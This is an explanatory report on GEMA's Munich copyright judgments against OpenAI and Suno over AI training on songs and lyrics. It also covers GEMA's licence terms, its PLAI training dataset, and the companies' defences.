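# GEMA's lawsuits against AI developers and its licence offer after the Suno ruling

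## GEMA, its two lawsuits in Munich and what the court ordered

GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sells licences to broadcasters, streaming services and others who use music, and pays the proceeds to the rightsholders. Since late 2024 it has been suing two American developers of generative AI, OpenAI and Suno, over songs that both companies used for training without a licence. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled for GEMA against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 11 November 2025. On 31 July 2026 it ruled against Suno, whose service turns typed instructions into finished songs. Neither judgment is final. GEMA regards both as test cases in its broader effort to get AI developers to buy licences. Eight days before the Suno judgment, it launched a licensed training dataset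 called PLAI.

### What GEMA licenses

An author joins GEMA by signing an authorisation agreement, which transfers to GEMA the rights to exploit the author's works. GEMA reports in *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its statement on the Suno ruling, that it has more than 100,000 members and represents over two million rightsholders worldwide. King (2026), writing for the legal news site JUVE Patent, puts the membership at about 103,000, while Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* puts it at about 95,000.

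Copyright law separates a song from its recording. The musical work is the composition together with any lyrics, and its writers first hold the rights in it. A sound recording, or master, captures one performance of that work. Performers and producers hold separate "neighbouring" rights in the recording, which usually end up with a record label. For "Daddy Cool", one of the songs in the Suno case, Frank Farian composed the music and George Reyam wrote the words, and Boney M. had the hit with it in 1976. Copying the Boney M. file to train a model involves both sets of rights, while generating a new recording that repeats the melody in a synthetic voice involves the rights in the work. According to GEMA's questions and answers on the lawsuits, the Suno suit does not cover the rights of performers and producers. The large record companies sued Suno separately.

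Two of the author's exclusive rights matter in the Munich cases. The reproduction right, in section 16 of the German Copyright Act, covers copying all or part of a work. The right of communication to the public, in section 15(2), covers making a work accessible to an audience. One form of such communication is "making available", defined in section 19a, which means letting people call up a work from a place and at a time of their choosing. An altered version also needs the author's consent if the original remains recognisable.

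### How a music generator works

In its Suno judgment, LG München I (2026) described how the model was trained. Suno assembled millions of complete recordings, because short excerpts do not show how a musical form develops over several minutes. It took the songs in dispute from YouTube by stream-ripping, bypassing the "rolling cipher", a technical barrier that hides the address where a file is stored. It also gathered metadata such as titles, genres and lyrics from freely accessible websites and bundled it with the audio files. Suno then cut the sound into segments, typically 10 to 50 milliseconds long, and converted each into a token, a numerical code for properties such as loudness, timbre and the presence of a voice. This conversion deliberately discarded finer detail. Training started from random parameters and adjusted them over many cycles, in billions of arithmetic steps, until the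 model related certain texts to certain sounds. Suno's system combines a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, which predicts the next token in a sequence, with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from artificially noisy audio. The finished model holds no audio files as such, and the central dispute in the case is whether it nonetheless contains the songs.

A Suno user types in lyrics or a description of a song, picks a style and a title, and within seconds gets two recordings to play, share or download. Ten songs a day are free. A subscription costs $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 for 2,000, and subscribers may use the results commercially. To produce evidence, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but gave no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm.

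### The course of the two cases

In May 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, GEMA's members' assembly amended the authorisation agreement so that GEMA could declare a rights reservation for its repertoire, which takes works out of the statutory exception for text and data mining. In December 2023 GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company and pointed to the reservation on its website, according to the judgment in the OpenAI case, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA sent a formal warning letter on 6 November 2024 and a week later sued both the American group company that launched ChatGPT and the Irish one that has offered it to users in the European Economic Area since December 2023.

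The suit concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three songs by the children's songwriter Rolf Zuckowski. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were.

Suno received its warning letter on 17 January 2025 and the lawsuit four days later. According to GEMA, Suno had not responded to repeated requests to take a licence. This second suit concerns GEMA's core business. Its subject is pieces of music as such, no longer lyrics, according to the law firm HÄRTING's *First day of hearings in the legal dispute GEMA vs Suno Inc* (2026). One song, Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", appears in both cases, for its lyrics in the first and its music in the second. The other five in the Suno case are "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool"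 and, for its refrain only, "Mambo No. 5". When GEMA announced the suit, it also named Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady", which is not among the six works the court ruled on.

In October 2025 GEMA added a claim under US law to its case against Suno over the copying for training, all of which took place in the United States. The 42nd Civil Chamber, which specialises in copyright, heard the parties on 9 March 2026 under Judge Elke Schwager, who had also handed down the OpenAI ruling. Henneberg (2026), in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, describes how the court listened to each original song followed by Suno's version. The chamber planned to rule on 12 June but postponed the ruling to 31 July.

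| | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 13 November 2024 | 21 January 2025 |
| Case number | 42 O 14139/24 | 42 O 763/25 |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Six compositions, one of them only for its refrain |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Suno versions 3.5 and 4 |
| Hearing | 29 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 |
| Judgment | 11 November 2025 | 31 July 2026 |
| Acts forbidden | Copying the lyrics in the models; copying them and making them available in the chatbot's outputs | Copying for training in the US; copying in the model in Germany; communication to the public by offering the service; copying and communicating altered versions |
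| Further orders | Disclosure of use and revenue; liability for damages, amount open | The same, for four of the six works |
| Maximum fine | €250,000 per breach | €250,000 per breach |
| Court costs | GEMA 20%, OpenAI 80% | Suno 100% |
| Status | Not final; OpenAI has appealed (6 U 3662/25 e) | Not final; Suno was considering an appeal when the court ruled |

### What the court ordered

The operative part of the Suno judgment forbids the company to do four things without GEMA's consent:

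1. copy the six works, in whole or in part, in the United States in order to train a music-generating model;
2. copy them in Germany by storing them as parameters or other data structures in such a model;
3. communicate them to the public in Germany by offering such a model, or an application that uses one;
4. copy altered versions of them and communicate these to the public, as happened in the outputs that GEMA submitted.

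For "Mambo No. 5", all of this applies only to the refrain, because GEMA relied solely on the rights of the arrangers who wrote it, David Lubega (Lou Bega) and Christian Pletschacher.

The court can fine Suno up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, a figure that appears in both the judgment and press reports. It would set the amount case by case and could order detention of up to six months instead. The fine punishes future breaches and is separate from any compensation for past conduct.

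Two other orders concern compensation. Suno must give GEMA a structured account of how often and how extensively it carried out the forbidden acts and what revenue it earned from them. For the acts in Germany, the account goes back to 1 July 2023, the month in which Suno released its first beta version; for the training in the United States, it has no starting date. The court also declared Suno liable for all the resulting damage but named no sum, since GEMA cannot calculate one until it has the account. Both orders exclude "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", for which GEMA had not sought disclosure or damages. GEMA had no supplementary agreement on AI uses with Frank Mertens, one of the songs' three co-authors, and argued that the other two could seek an injunction without him.

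The third ban prohibits Suno from communicating these six works to the public by offering a model. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes it more broadly, as an order to stop offering the model in Germany. A Suno model that did not contain the works would seem to fall outside the ban. For a model that does contain them, however, the ban may have almost the same effect as the broader order, unless Suno can remove the songs or takes a licence.

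The orders against OpenAI follow the same pattern as those against Suno, but only the Suno judgment bans the copying that goes into a training dataset. The OpenAI orders forbid the company to copy the nine lyrics in its models, as in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and to copy them or make them available in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, before the ruling.

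GEMA can enforce the Suno judgment provisionally, before any appeal ends, if it first deposits security: €150,000 for each of the four bans and €70,000 for disclosure and the declaration on damages. King's report on the day of the judgment that it was not yet enforceable needs that qualification. The deposit protects a defendant who obeys an order that a higher court later overturns. In the OpenAI case, the security is €200,000 per ban. The defendants wanted a higher figure, citing the profit they would lose if they had to withdraw the models for about 18 months, until an appeal hearing. The court was not persuaded, because OpenAI had itself said that training a new model would take six months and had not backed up its figures for lost profit.

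In both cases, once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the court's orders on a quarter page in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at the defendant's expense.

### What GEMA lost

GEMA's clearest defeat came in the OpenAI case. ChatGPT often garbled the lyrics it returned, and GEMA wanted the court to stop OpenAI from presenting these versions as the work of the named lyricists. It relied on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution and which can protect a person against false attributions. LG München I dismissed the claim. It held that this protection applies when someone credits an author with another person's work, but ChatGPT's outputs were still altered versions of the lyricists' own texts. It also found that any harm affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where the right protects less, and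 was not serious enough to count there. For two of the songs, "36 Grad" and "Junge", ChatGPT had named the bands that perform them instead of the lyricists.

GEMA's fallback claim relied on the author's right to decide how a work carries their name. It also failed, because the ban on the outputs already gave GEMA more than a ban on the naming would have. GEMA bears a fifth of the costs because this claim failed. The judges left open whether the garbled versions distort the works, which would infringe a separate moral right of the author.

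LG München I granted GEMA its bans against Suno and ordered Suno to pay all the costs, but it rejected GEMA's main argument, that Suno had made the songs available under section 19a. It accepted GEMA's alternative argument, that there was a communication to the public of the general kind. In the OpenAI case, however, the same chamber had treated lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as having been made available. The summary in *GEMA v. Suno* (2024), a case tracker by the law firm CMS, wrongly names the making-available right as the one that Suno's outputs infringed.

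### Why the judgments bind only the parties

The Munich Regional Court is the first of three levels for a case like this. The losing side can appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which examines both the facts and the law. The highest level is the Federal Court of Justice, which reviews only questions of law. Judges at every level may ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret EU copyright law, and a court of last resort generally has to ask if the answer is in doubt. The Munich chamber was not required to ask and did not do so in either case, although GEMA requested a referral in the OpenAI case and Suno requested one in the Suno case.

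German law has no general rule of binding precedent. A civil judgment settles the dispute between the parties, so the Munich orders do not apply to other developers with similar models, and other German courts may decide the opposite. That would remain true even if both judgments became final as they stand. A ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, however, would carry far more weight with other courts, and a CJEU ruling on the meaning of EU law would bind them.

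The court's orders in the Suno case bind only Suno and cover six songs. For the rest of its repertoire, GEMA depends on further lawsuits or on developers who agree to pay. GEMA describes the result more broadly in its statement on the case, saying the court confirmed that AI service providers need licences from it even under US copyright law. The court did reason that a developer in Suno's position needs permission.

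## Why GEMA wants AI developers to pay, and the licences it offers

GEMA is willing to let AI systems use its members' music, but it wants developers to buy a licence and to keep paying for as long as the music earns them money. In its answers to questions about the lawsuits, GEMA says it is seeking a licence fee for the authors and publishers whose works underlie the models.

### The argument for payment at every stage

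Music generators depend on songs that people wrote for what they can do with melody, harmony and rhythm, and GEMA builds its case on this dependence. In GEMA's statement on the Suno ruling, its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said, "Artificial intelligence is nothing without humans." Earlier, in GEMA's announcement of its AI Charter, supervisory board chair Ralf Weigand complained that companies had trained on creators' works for years and then presented the creators with a fait accompli.

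GEMA rejected a "buyout", a lump sum for training data, in *AI and music* (2024), the announcement of its licence model. It called such a payment far too little given the revenue a trained model can bring in. Its general counsel, Kai Welp, made the same point in spring 2026 in *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, an interview with ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation. He argued that if people played nothing but AI music on Spotify, the songwriters whose works made that music possible should share in the income from it.

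GEMA therefore divides the business into three stages and wants authors to earn at each. *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio* (Welp, 2026), a set of slides for a Munich symposium, lists them as training, the generation of output and the further use of that output. A Suno subscription brings in money at the generation stage. Further use includes a subscriber putting a generated song on a streaming service or a café playing it in the background.

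GEMA's AI Charter (2024) sets out ten principles for generative AI. The principle on sharing revenue follows the same scheme, but adds that a developer should owe payment wherever it offers its tool or the resulting music, regardless of where it trained the model. Otherwise a company could avoid payment by training in a country with weaker copyright law. GEMA also wants payment for models trained on synthetic data, which is produced by other AI systems, because that data also derives from human works. Under other principles, developers would have to disclose which works they trained on and ask collecting societies which content is free to use. They could not shift responsibility for infringing output to their users.

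GEMA also argues that AI-generated music competes with songwriters' work. A shop that switches to generated background music may stop paying songwriters and pay a technology company instead. In January 2024 GEMA and SACEM, its French counterpart, published a study by the consultancy Goldmedia, for which they had surveyed their members. Welp recalls about 10,000 usable responses. Goldmedia forecast that creators could lose up to 27 per cent of their income by 2028, according to *AI Act kann nur erster wichtiger Schritt sein*, a GEMA article in the cultural policy newspaper Politik & Kultur. Goldmedia also expected the market for generative AI in music to exceed $3 billion by then. Welp puts the creators' loss at several hundred million euros a year.

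That forecast is almost three years old, and the evidence since then is mixed. GEMA's *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2026), the agenda for its members' assembly, reports that nearly 40 per cent of the tracks uploaded daily to the streaming service Deezer were entirely AI-generated by January 2026. Welp also reports that more and more music users say they play only AI music and so owe GEMA nothing, and that radio stations broadcast it at night, but points out that uploads are not the same as listens. GEMA's own income rose slightly in 2025, to €1.338 billion, and its streaming income grew by about 11 per cent to €319 million. The predicted loss was therefore not yet visible in GEMA's total income, but the forecast is for 2028, and these figures cannot show what GEMA would have earned without AI music. The study also comes from two societies that want developers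 to pay, and it draws on a survey of people who fear for their income.

GEMA's argument goes further than the Munich judgments. The court held that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. GEMA also wants a share of the income from songs that resemble no particular work. Its economic argument is strong, because developers could not sell subscriptions to a music generator that would not exist without human songs. Its argument is weaker under existing law, because copyright protects particular works, so a songwriter who grew up on Boney M. owes nothing for a new song that borrows none of their material.

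GEMA replies that a model is not a songwriter, because it calculates probabilities from parameters it had to derive from human works. *Two components*, GEMA's description of the licence, calls the systematic collection and evaluation of the world's music an unprecedented use of protected material. GEMA also maintains that generated music contains protectable elements of the training works. But Welp concedes that nobody can currently measure how much of an original a given output contains.

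That gap also affects who would receive the money. No method shows how often a model drew on a particular song, even a famous one. Welp argues that GEMA already has this problem elsewhere, since nobody records what a restaurant plays in the background or checks what people copy at home. GEMA still distributes the restaurant's fee and the private copying levy, which brought in €50.6 million in 2025, based on indicators of what people generally use. Welp would do something similar for AI, and expects lesser-known authors to benefit because GEMA's more successful works regularly subsidise them. An author's payment would then depend only loosely on what a model took from that author's songs.

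### The mandate from members

GEMA has had express authority to declare the rights reservation since 2022, but its power to sell AI licences rests on a broader grant. Members also transfer their rights in "unknown types of use", German copyright law's term for ways of exploiting a work that did not exist when the author signed. GEMA concludes from this that it holds the rights to use musical works for generative AI. In 2025 the assembly adopted a new version of the authorisation agreement, which GEMA's members' magazine, *virtuos 1/2025* (2025), describes as an editorial revision.

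For lyrics, members can also choose whether to give GEMA the "graphic rights", which cover the written text rather than the sung words. GEMA's subsidiaries use these rights to license music services that display lyrics during playback. Every author and publisher in the OpenAI suit separately agreed that GEMA could rely on them in court. GEMA sought the authors' and publishers' consent to the test cases, although according to Welp it could have brought them in its own name without asking.

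GEMA's mandate may cover authors less uniformly than its general statement suggests. In the Suno case, GEMA had no supplementary agreement on AI uses with one co-author, which limited its claims over two songs. A developer that wants to license the full repertoire would have reason to ask which works lack such an agreement and whether that matters.

Welp knows of no members who want GEMA to refuse AI uses altogether. Welp told ZEVEDI that people who make music for a living have an interest in selling it and know they cannot stop some of the largest companies in the world.

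### From the reservation to the lawsuits and PLAI

With each step, GEMA has tried to take away a reply that a developer could give to a demand for payment.

GEMA uses the rights reservation to counter the claim that the text and data mining exception already permits training. It extended the reservation to uses abroad, as far as foreign law allows. According to GEMA's *Text and data mining*, broadcasters and online services that make its repertoire available must also declare the reservation, in machine-readable form. GEMA needs their help because it does not put the songs online itself. One composition may appear in radio streams, on YouTube and in a video of somebody singing it at home, and Welp considers it impossible to attach a reservation to every source. Even a valid reservation does not physically prevent anyone from downloading a song.

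GEMA presented its licence model at the Reeperbahn Festival on 19 September 2024. It could already tell developers that they needed permission, and the model allowed it to tell them what permission would cost. Welp uses the model to rebut the excuse that developers have no legal way to obtain music. The trade publication RightsTech's *GEMA Unveils AI Licensing Model Details, Including Developer Fee* (2024) reported further terms that October and called the fee mandatory. The fee is mandatory within GEMA's model, but a developer that disputes needing a licence will not pay it unless a court or legislature intervenes.

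Before suing OpenAI in November 2024, GEMA had written to operators of AI systems to tell them they must obtain a licence, according to its press release on the suit, which Pressat distributed. Lyrics made a convenient first test because GEMA could simply compare ChatGPT's answers with the originals and point to services such as Spotify that pay to show the same words. At the hearing, Welp said developers had been using unresolved legal questions as a pretext for not paying, according to GEMA's *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*. The judgment of November 2025 answered some of those questions, but OpenAI has appealed.

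The suit against Suno in January 2025 extended the dispute to playable music, where proof was harder. Staff transcribed Suno's outputs into lead sheets, which notate a song's melody, chords and words, and compared them with lead sheets of the originals. GEMA later added the claim over training in the United States, which is central to its argument that payment should not depend on where a developer trains. GEMA's *Fragen und Antworten zu den KI-Klagen gegen Suno AI und Open AI* (2025), published the day it filed the suit, says that GEMA was in contact with the relevant developers but that the licence was not yet established on the market. Welp describes the lawsuits as a way to create the pressure that a licensing market needs. The two sides discussed a settlement during the Suno hearing, but by Welp's account Suno insisted that it needed no licence.

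PLAI came last, on 23 July 2026. It gave GEMA a product and a paying customer to cite as proof that a developer can train legally and pay creators. But it serves a different group of companies from the one GEMA is suing.

### What a generative AI service would pay

The licence model has two parts. One covers the developer's own business, from training to output, and the other covers what happens to the music afterwards. GEMA's terms for the first part are these:

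- **Who needs it.** Every provider of a generative AI service on the German market, wherever it trained the model.
- **What it permits.** Training on GEMA's repertoire, including both the initial training and later fine-tuning, in whatever format the developer uses the works. It also covers the generation of music.
- **The regular fee.** 30 per cent of all net income from the model or system. This includes subscription fees and other revenue from output on the provider's platform. There is no separate charge for training.
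- **The minimum.** A fee that depends on the amount of output, so that authors still receive something if a service earns little or nothing.

The second part applies when someone reuses generated music commercially, for example on a streaming platform or as background music. GEMA wants at least as much for this as it would receive for music written entirely by people. It says the payment would benefit users, who could then be sure they are not infringing anyone's rights. At present, users cannot tell whether a generated song copies an existing one.

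The 30 per cent rate dates from autumn 2024 and still appears on GEMA's page about the licence model. In an overview of its AI policy published after the launch of PLAI, GEMA continues to offer the two-part licence and announces no new rate. It justifies the high share by calling generative AI one of the most intensive uses of music. A developer that negotiated might pay a different amount.

GEMA may also want to use an old evidentiary rule to collect fees for the later use of AI-generated music. Under the "GEMA presumption", German courts assume that music played in public is protected and that GEMA represents the rights in it, unless the user shows otherwise. Welp argues that this should apply to AI music too. A bar owner could then not avoid the fee just by saying that a machine had composed the music. The presumption would make the fee easier to collect, but it would not settle whether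 a generated song that copies no existing work uses anything that GEMA can license.

### An example with €10 million of net income

Suppose that a developer has €10 million a year of net income that falls under the licence. The regular fee would be:

€10,000,000 × 0.30 = €3,000,000

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. "Net income" means revenue after deductions such as VAT, and not profit. GEMA does not define the term in its description of the model, but it counts subscription fees, which points to revenue. If it meant profit, a developer with €10 million of revenue and €1 million of profit would owe only €300,000.
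2. The whole €10 million counts. GEMA addresses services on the German market without specifying whether it would take its share from their worldwide income. If it counted only German income, and this came to €2 million, the fee would be €600,000.
3. GEMA gives no discount for training music outside its repertoire.
4. The minimum fee comes to less than €3 million.
5. The developer pays for rights in sound recordings separately, and whoever reuses the songs pays for that use.

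On these assumptions the developer keeps €7 million, from which it must pay for recordings, computing and staff.

GEMA has published no figure for the minimum. If it works as a floor, which fits its stated purpose, the developer owes the larger of 30 per cent of net income and the minimum rate per output multiplied by the number of outputs. Suppose the €10 million comes from 500 million songs, or 2 cents a song. That is about what a Suno subscriber pays per song, in dollars, on the $10 plan if they use all 500 songs a month. The regular fee would then be 0.6 cents a song, and the minimum would apply only if it were set higher than that. The minimum would matter most for free accounts. A user who generates Suno's ten free songs every day for 30 days makes 300 songs but pays no subscription, so the 30 per cent fee would yield nothing from that user.

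The example also helps explain why GEMA insists on payment for later use. It had €1.149 billion to distribute in 2025, and losing 27 per cent of that would mean a loss of about €310 million. To replace that with a 30 per cent share alone, GEMA would need AI services to earn just over €1 billion a year in relevant net income, roughly a third of the entire market that Goldmedia expected for 2028. The comparison is rough, since the forecast was not about GEMA's payouts specifically, but it suggests that subscriptions to music generators alone would be unlikely to make up for such a loss.

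### PLAI, a dataset for other kinds of AI tools

PLAI is a collection of music files that a developer can use for training without obtaining the rights elsewhere. According to GEMA's product page, it holds about 57,000 works in about 178,000 audio files, from more than 60 genres. It includes selected works from GEMA's repertoire and production music, which companies keep ready for use in films, advertising and broadcasts. Only customers can access it.

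Each file comes with metadata, which a developer would otherwise have to compile. The basic data include genre, tempo, key, instruments and chords. More detailed entries mark where sections begin and end and where passages repeat, and give the singer's language or vocal style. Other labels describe the mood, target audience or cultural context. A recording with correct chord labels is much more useful for training a program to recognise chords than the recording alone.

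The recordings and metadata come from five partners: Sonoton Music, Intervox Production Music, Bailer Music Publishing, Music Sculptor and Earmotion Audio Creation. The dataset is open to further contributors, including foreign or domestic collecting societies. GEMA promises all contributors a proportionate share of the proceeds, but it advertises the dataset without a price and has not published how it calculates the shares.

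The first customer is Klangio, a Karlsruhe company whose software turns recordings into sheet music. It negotiated an individual licence agreement with GEMA, with advice from the law firm SZA Schilling, Zutt & Anschütz (SZA, 2026). In GEMA's launch announcement, Klangio's chief executive, Sebastian Murgul, called PLAI the solution the company had been waiting for.

Klangio is a typical customer for PLAI because a transcription does not compete with the song it transcribes. GEMA restricts PLAI to tools that help musicians with analysis, transcription and other production steps and do not generate new audio or compositions. The offer is therefore not intended for companies like Suno, and GEMA stated at the launch that they still need a licence.

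| | Licence for generative AI services | PLAI |
|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | Services that generate music for users in Germany | Tools that do not compete with the training music |
| Music covered | GEMA's repertoire | About 57,000 works |
| Audio files and metadata | Not part of the published terms | Included |
| Rights in the musical works | Included | Included |
| Rights in the recordings | Not included | Included |
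| Fee | 30% of net income, with a minimum | No published price |
| Later use of generated music | Separate payment | No generated music intended |

A licence for the whole repertoire would let a developer use an enormous number of compositions, including famous ones, but the developer would still need an agreement with whoever owns the masters to copy the recordings. A PLAI customer gets everything it needs for training in one contract, but only for the selection in the dataset. Buying PLAI would not cover songs that a company had already copied without permission.

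PLAI thus partly supports GEMA's claim that licensed training is practical. Klangio's agreement shows that a developer of specialised software will pay for clean, well-labelled data, but it leaves open whether a music generator can do without the world's best-known songs, or whether its owner would pay a 30 per cent share to use them.

### GEMA's reading of its wins and its demands on lawmakers

GEMA treated the Suno judgment as a victory on principle. Holzmüller said that models built on stolen intellectual property have no protection under the law, and that companies operating in Europe must answer to European courts. Weigand called it a landmark day for music creators around the world and said that GEMA could now enforce their rights in countries including the United States. The Munich court did apply US law to Suno's training in the United States, but a first-instance judgment cannot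 establish Weigand's claim about enforcement, because a higher court may disagree.

Welp was more cautious about what the courts can achieve. After the ruling, Welp said that Suno's system had evidently stored large amounts of almost complete works, and that recent research suggested the problem was much larger. But GEMA would need help from European lawmakers to stop developers from moving to countries that do not respect copyright. In the ZEVEDI interview, Welp had also said that GEMA cannot build a market if it has to prove, for every service, which works the developer used. GEMA therefore wants a duty to disclose training data, and recognition that a representative rightsholder such as GEMA can declare the reservation centrally. Welp's slides also propose extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can license works by authors who are not its members.

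Some politicians fear that such rules would keep AI companies out of Europe. Welp calls this a fallacy, arguing that the United States also regulates AI and that no developer will give up hundreds of millions of European users. Welp thinks the argument mainly helps companies avoid paying.

In spring 2026, Holzmüller and Weigand told GEMA's members that its lawsuits were setting the terms of the political debate in Europe. On 20 November, the culture ministers of 15 EU states, including Germany and France, put copyright and generative AI on the agenda of a Council meeting and called for action. Germany's culture commissioner said the 15 states had asked the European Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible. Holzmüller welcomed the initiative as a significant step (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*).

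A week later the German news agency dpa reported that the German government had proposed a new EU-wide right to payment when AI systems generate content that competes with human works. The money would go through collecting societies. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, payment would depend on where a system generates the content, and Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig had said earlier that month that it should be due even if no existing work is recognisable in the output. This comes close to GEMA's position and would give GEMA a legal basis for charging for output that copies no particular song. The proposal suggests that existing copyright law does not clearly cover such output.

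GEMA wants its members to earn from both training and output. Under the German plan, however, only rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free would receive the new payment, while those who object could still negotiate their own licences (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). GEMA has declared a reservation on its members' behalf, and it would apparently have to withdraw it before they could receive the payment.

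## How Suno and OpenAI defend themselves and answered the rulings

Suno and OpenAI both argue that a model learns from songs without keeping copies of them. Suno has argued this in most detail in the United States, where the major record labels sued it in June 2024. That dispute concerns recordings, not compositions, so some of Suno's American arguments are of little use in Munich.

### The case for learning from existing songs

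In its first answer to the labels' complaint, Suno (2024) compared its model to a human musician who has studied how different genres sound and how their songs are built, and argued that nobody owns a genre such as jazz or rap. Suno said the model derived statistical insights from tens of millions of recordings, such as the usual structure of a pop song or how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop. It denied that the model is a library of existing music from which it stitches samples together.

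In *The Future of Music* (2024), a blog post published the same day, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, compared training to a child listening religiously to rock music and then writing new rock songs, and concluded that "learning is not infringing". The post added that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Apple also train their models on the open internet. In Munich, OpenAI similarly argued that its language models do not store or copy specific data but reflect in their settings what they have learnt, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

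Much depends on whether Suno's outputs are new, because a child who grew up to publish a song with the melody of "Daddy Cool" would need permission too. Suno's American defence assumes they are new. It describes the copies made for training as an intermediate step, which nobody sees or hears, in making a product that doesn't infringe. US courts have allowed such copying as fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses. Suno cites a ruling that let Google copy whole library collections to build a searchable index of books. It also cites a case in which a company copied Sega's operating system to make video games that competed with Sega's.

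The labels made this argument easier by not claiming that Suno's outputs infringe their rights. US law lets anyone make a recording that imitates an older one, as long as it contains none of the original sounds. But that rule applies only to sound recordings, and GEMA claimed that the outputs infringe the rights in its members' compositions.

Suno's own filing shows why the difference matters. The labels' lawyers had entered the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and said the resulting song had the rhythm of the original chorus and a similar melodic shape. Suno replied that these features belong largely to the composition, whose publishers were not suing, and that the lawyers had apparently infringed the publishers' rights themselves by entering the lyrics. This is a good answer to a record label, but it comes close to acknowledging that such a song can be a problem for the owner of the composition.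 Suno would hold the user responsible for that. OpenAI likewise argued in Munich that users produce the chatbot's outputs and are responsible for them.

### Competition and the cost of licences

Suno presents the labels' lawsuit as an attempt to keep out a competitor. It estimates that the labels control well over 75 per cent of the recordings Americans tend to listen to, and accuses them of using that power against smaller labels. It also cites earlier resistance to new technology: musicians lobbied against records in the 1930s, leaders of the American Federation of Musicians voted to ban synthesisers in the 1960s, and a branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban drum machines in the 1980s. In all three cases the objectors were working musicians who feared for their income, so they were more like GEMA's members than like the labels.

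The argument about market power could also apply to licensing. If developers needed permission for every song they trained on, they would have to accept the terms of a few large rightsholders, which a company like Google could afford more easily than a start-up. GEMA's licence would reduce this advantage, because its regular fee rises and falls with the developer's income.

Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, Music Business Worldwide reported. In February, Suno said it was on pace for $300 million in annual revenue. If GEMA's 30 per cent applied to all of that revenue, the fee would be $90 million a year. Suno could probably afford this, but it would be a heavy cost for a company that also has to pay record labels.

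### What Suno has said about its training data

Suno revealed its sources gradually. In early 2024 it told Bloomberg News that it had trained on publicly available data from the internet, but would not say exactly what data, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2024). After the labels sued that June, Shulman said Suno had designed its technology "not to memorise and regurgitate pre-existing content", Complete Music Update (2024) reported. The labels' trade association, the RIAA, complained that Suno was still avoiding the question of which recordings it had copied.

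Suno went much further in its court filing that August, writing that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and that these presumably included the labels' recordings. It said it had respected paywalls and password protections, but it did not name YouTube. In May 2025 Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

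On 1 September 2026, a month after the Munich judgment, Suno (2026) formally admitted in its answer to the labels' amended complaint that it had obtained training audio from YouTube using YT-DLP, a program for downloading online video and audio. This does not strictly contradict its 2024 filing, since anyone can play most songs on YouTube without a password. But in that filing Suno left out its downloading from YouTube, the detail that matters most to the dispute over stream-ripping.

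Suno denies that the downloads broke US law. It argued in October 2025 that the relevant statute forbids bypassing controls on access to a work, but not controls on copying it. On 18 August 2026, the judge allowed the labels to bring their stream-ripping claim. Suno now also argues that they have no standing to bring it.

In Munich, Suno did not dispute that it had trained its models on all six works, King and Morrison Foerster report, so GEMA did not have to prove this, which would have been difficult. In the American case, Suno had argued that an output resembling "Johnny B. Goode" does not show which recording the model learned from, because Spotify has hundreds of versions. That argument would have helped Suno little against GEMA, since every cover contains the composition.

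### The defences in the Munich court

According to CMS, King and Morrison Foerster, Suno argued that copyright does not protect the six pieces and that they are not recognisable in the outputs. It said that the model contains learned patterns and no training data, and that GEMA's prompts caused any similarity. Suno also argued that the Munich court had no jurisdiction over the American training, that fair use permits this training, and that nothing Suno did in Germany counts as a use under copyright law. It argued that the text and data mining exception would cover any such use, and that denying Suno the exception would violate its freedom to conduct a business. Suno also claimed that a developer meets its copyright obligations by publishing the training data summary required by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's defence overlapped with Suno's on what a model stores and who is responsible for its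 outputs. The chamber rejected these defences in both cases.

### How the companies responded

On 31 July 2026, the day it lost, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the ruling "rests on a fundamental mischaracterization of how Suno's technology works", and that the court had also misjudged how people use the service and how US law applies. Suno said it had trained its models from the beginning to create new songs, not to reproduce existing ones, and that it was considering all its options, including an appeal. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, a dpa report, carried the main part of the statement. Suno did not explain in the statement why its models had returned songs so close to the originals, or respond to GEMA's demand that it take a licence.

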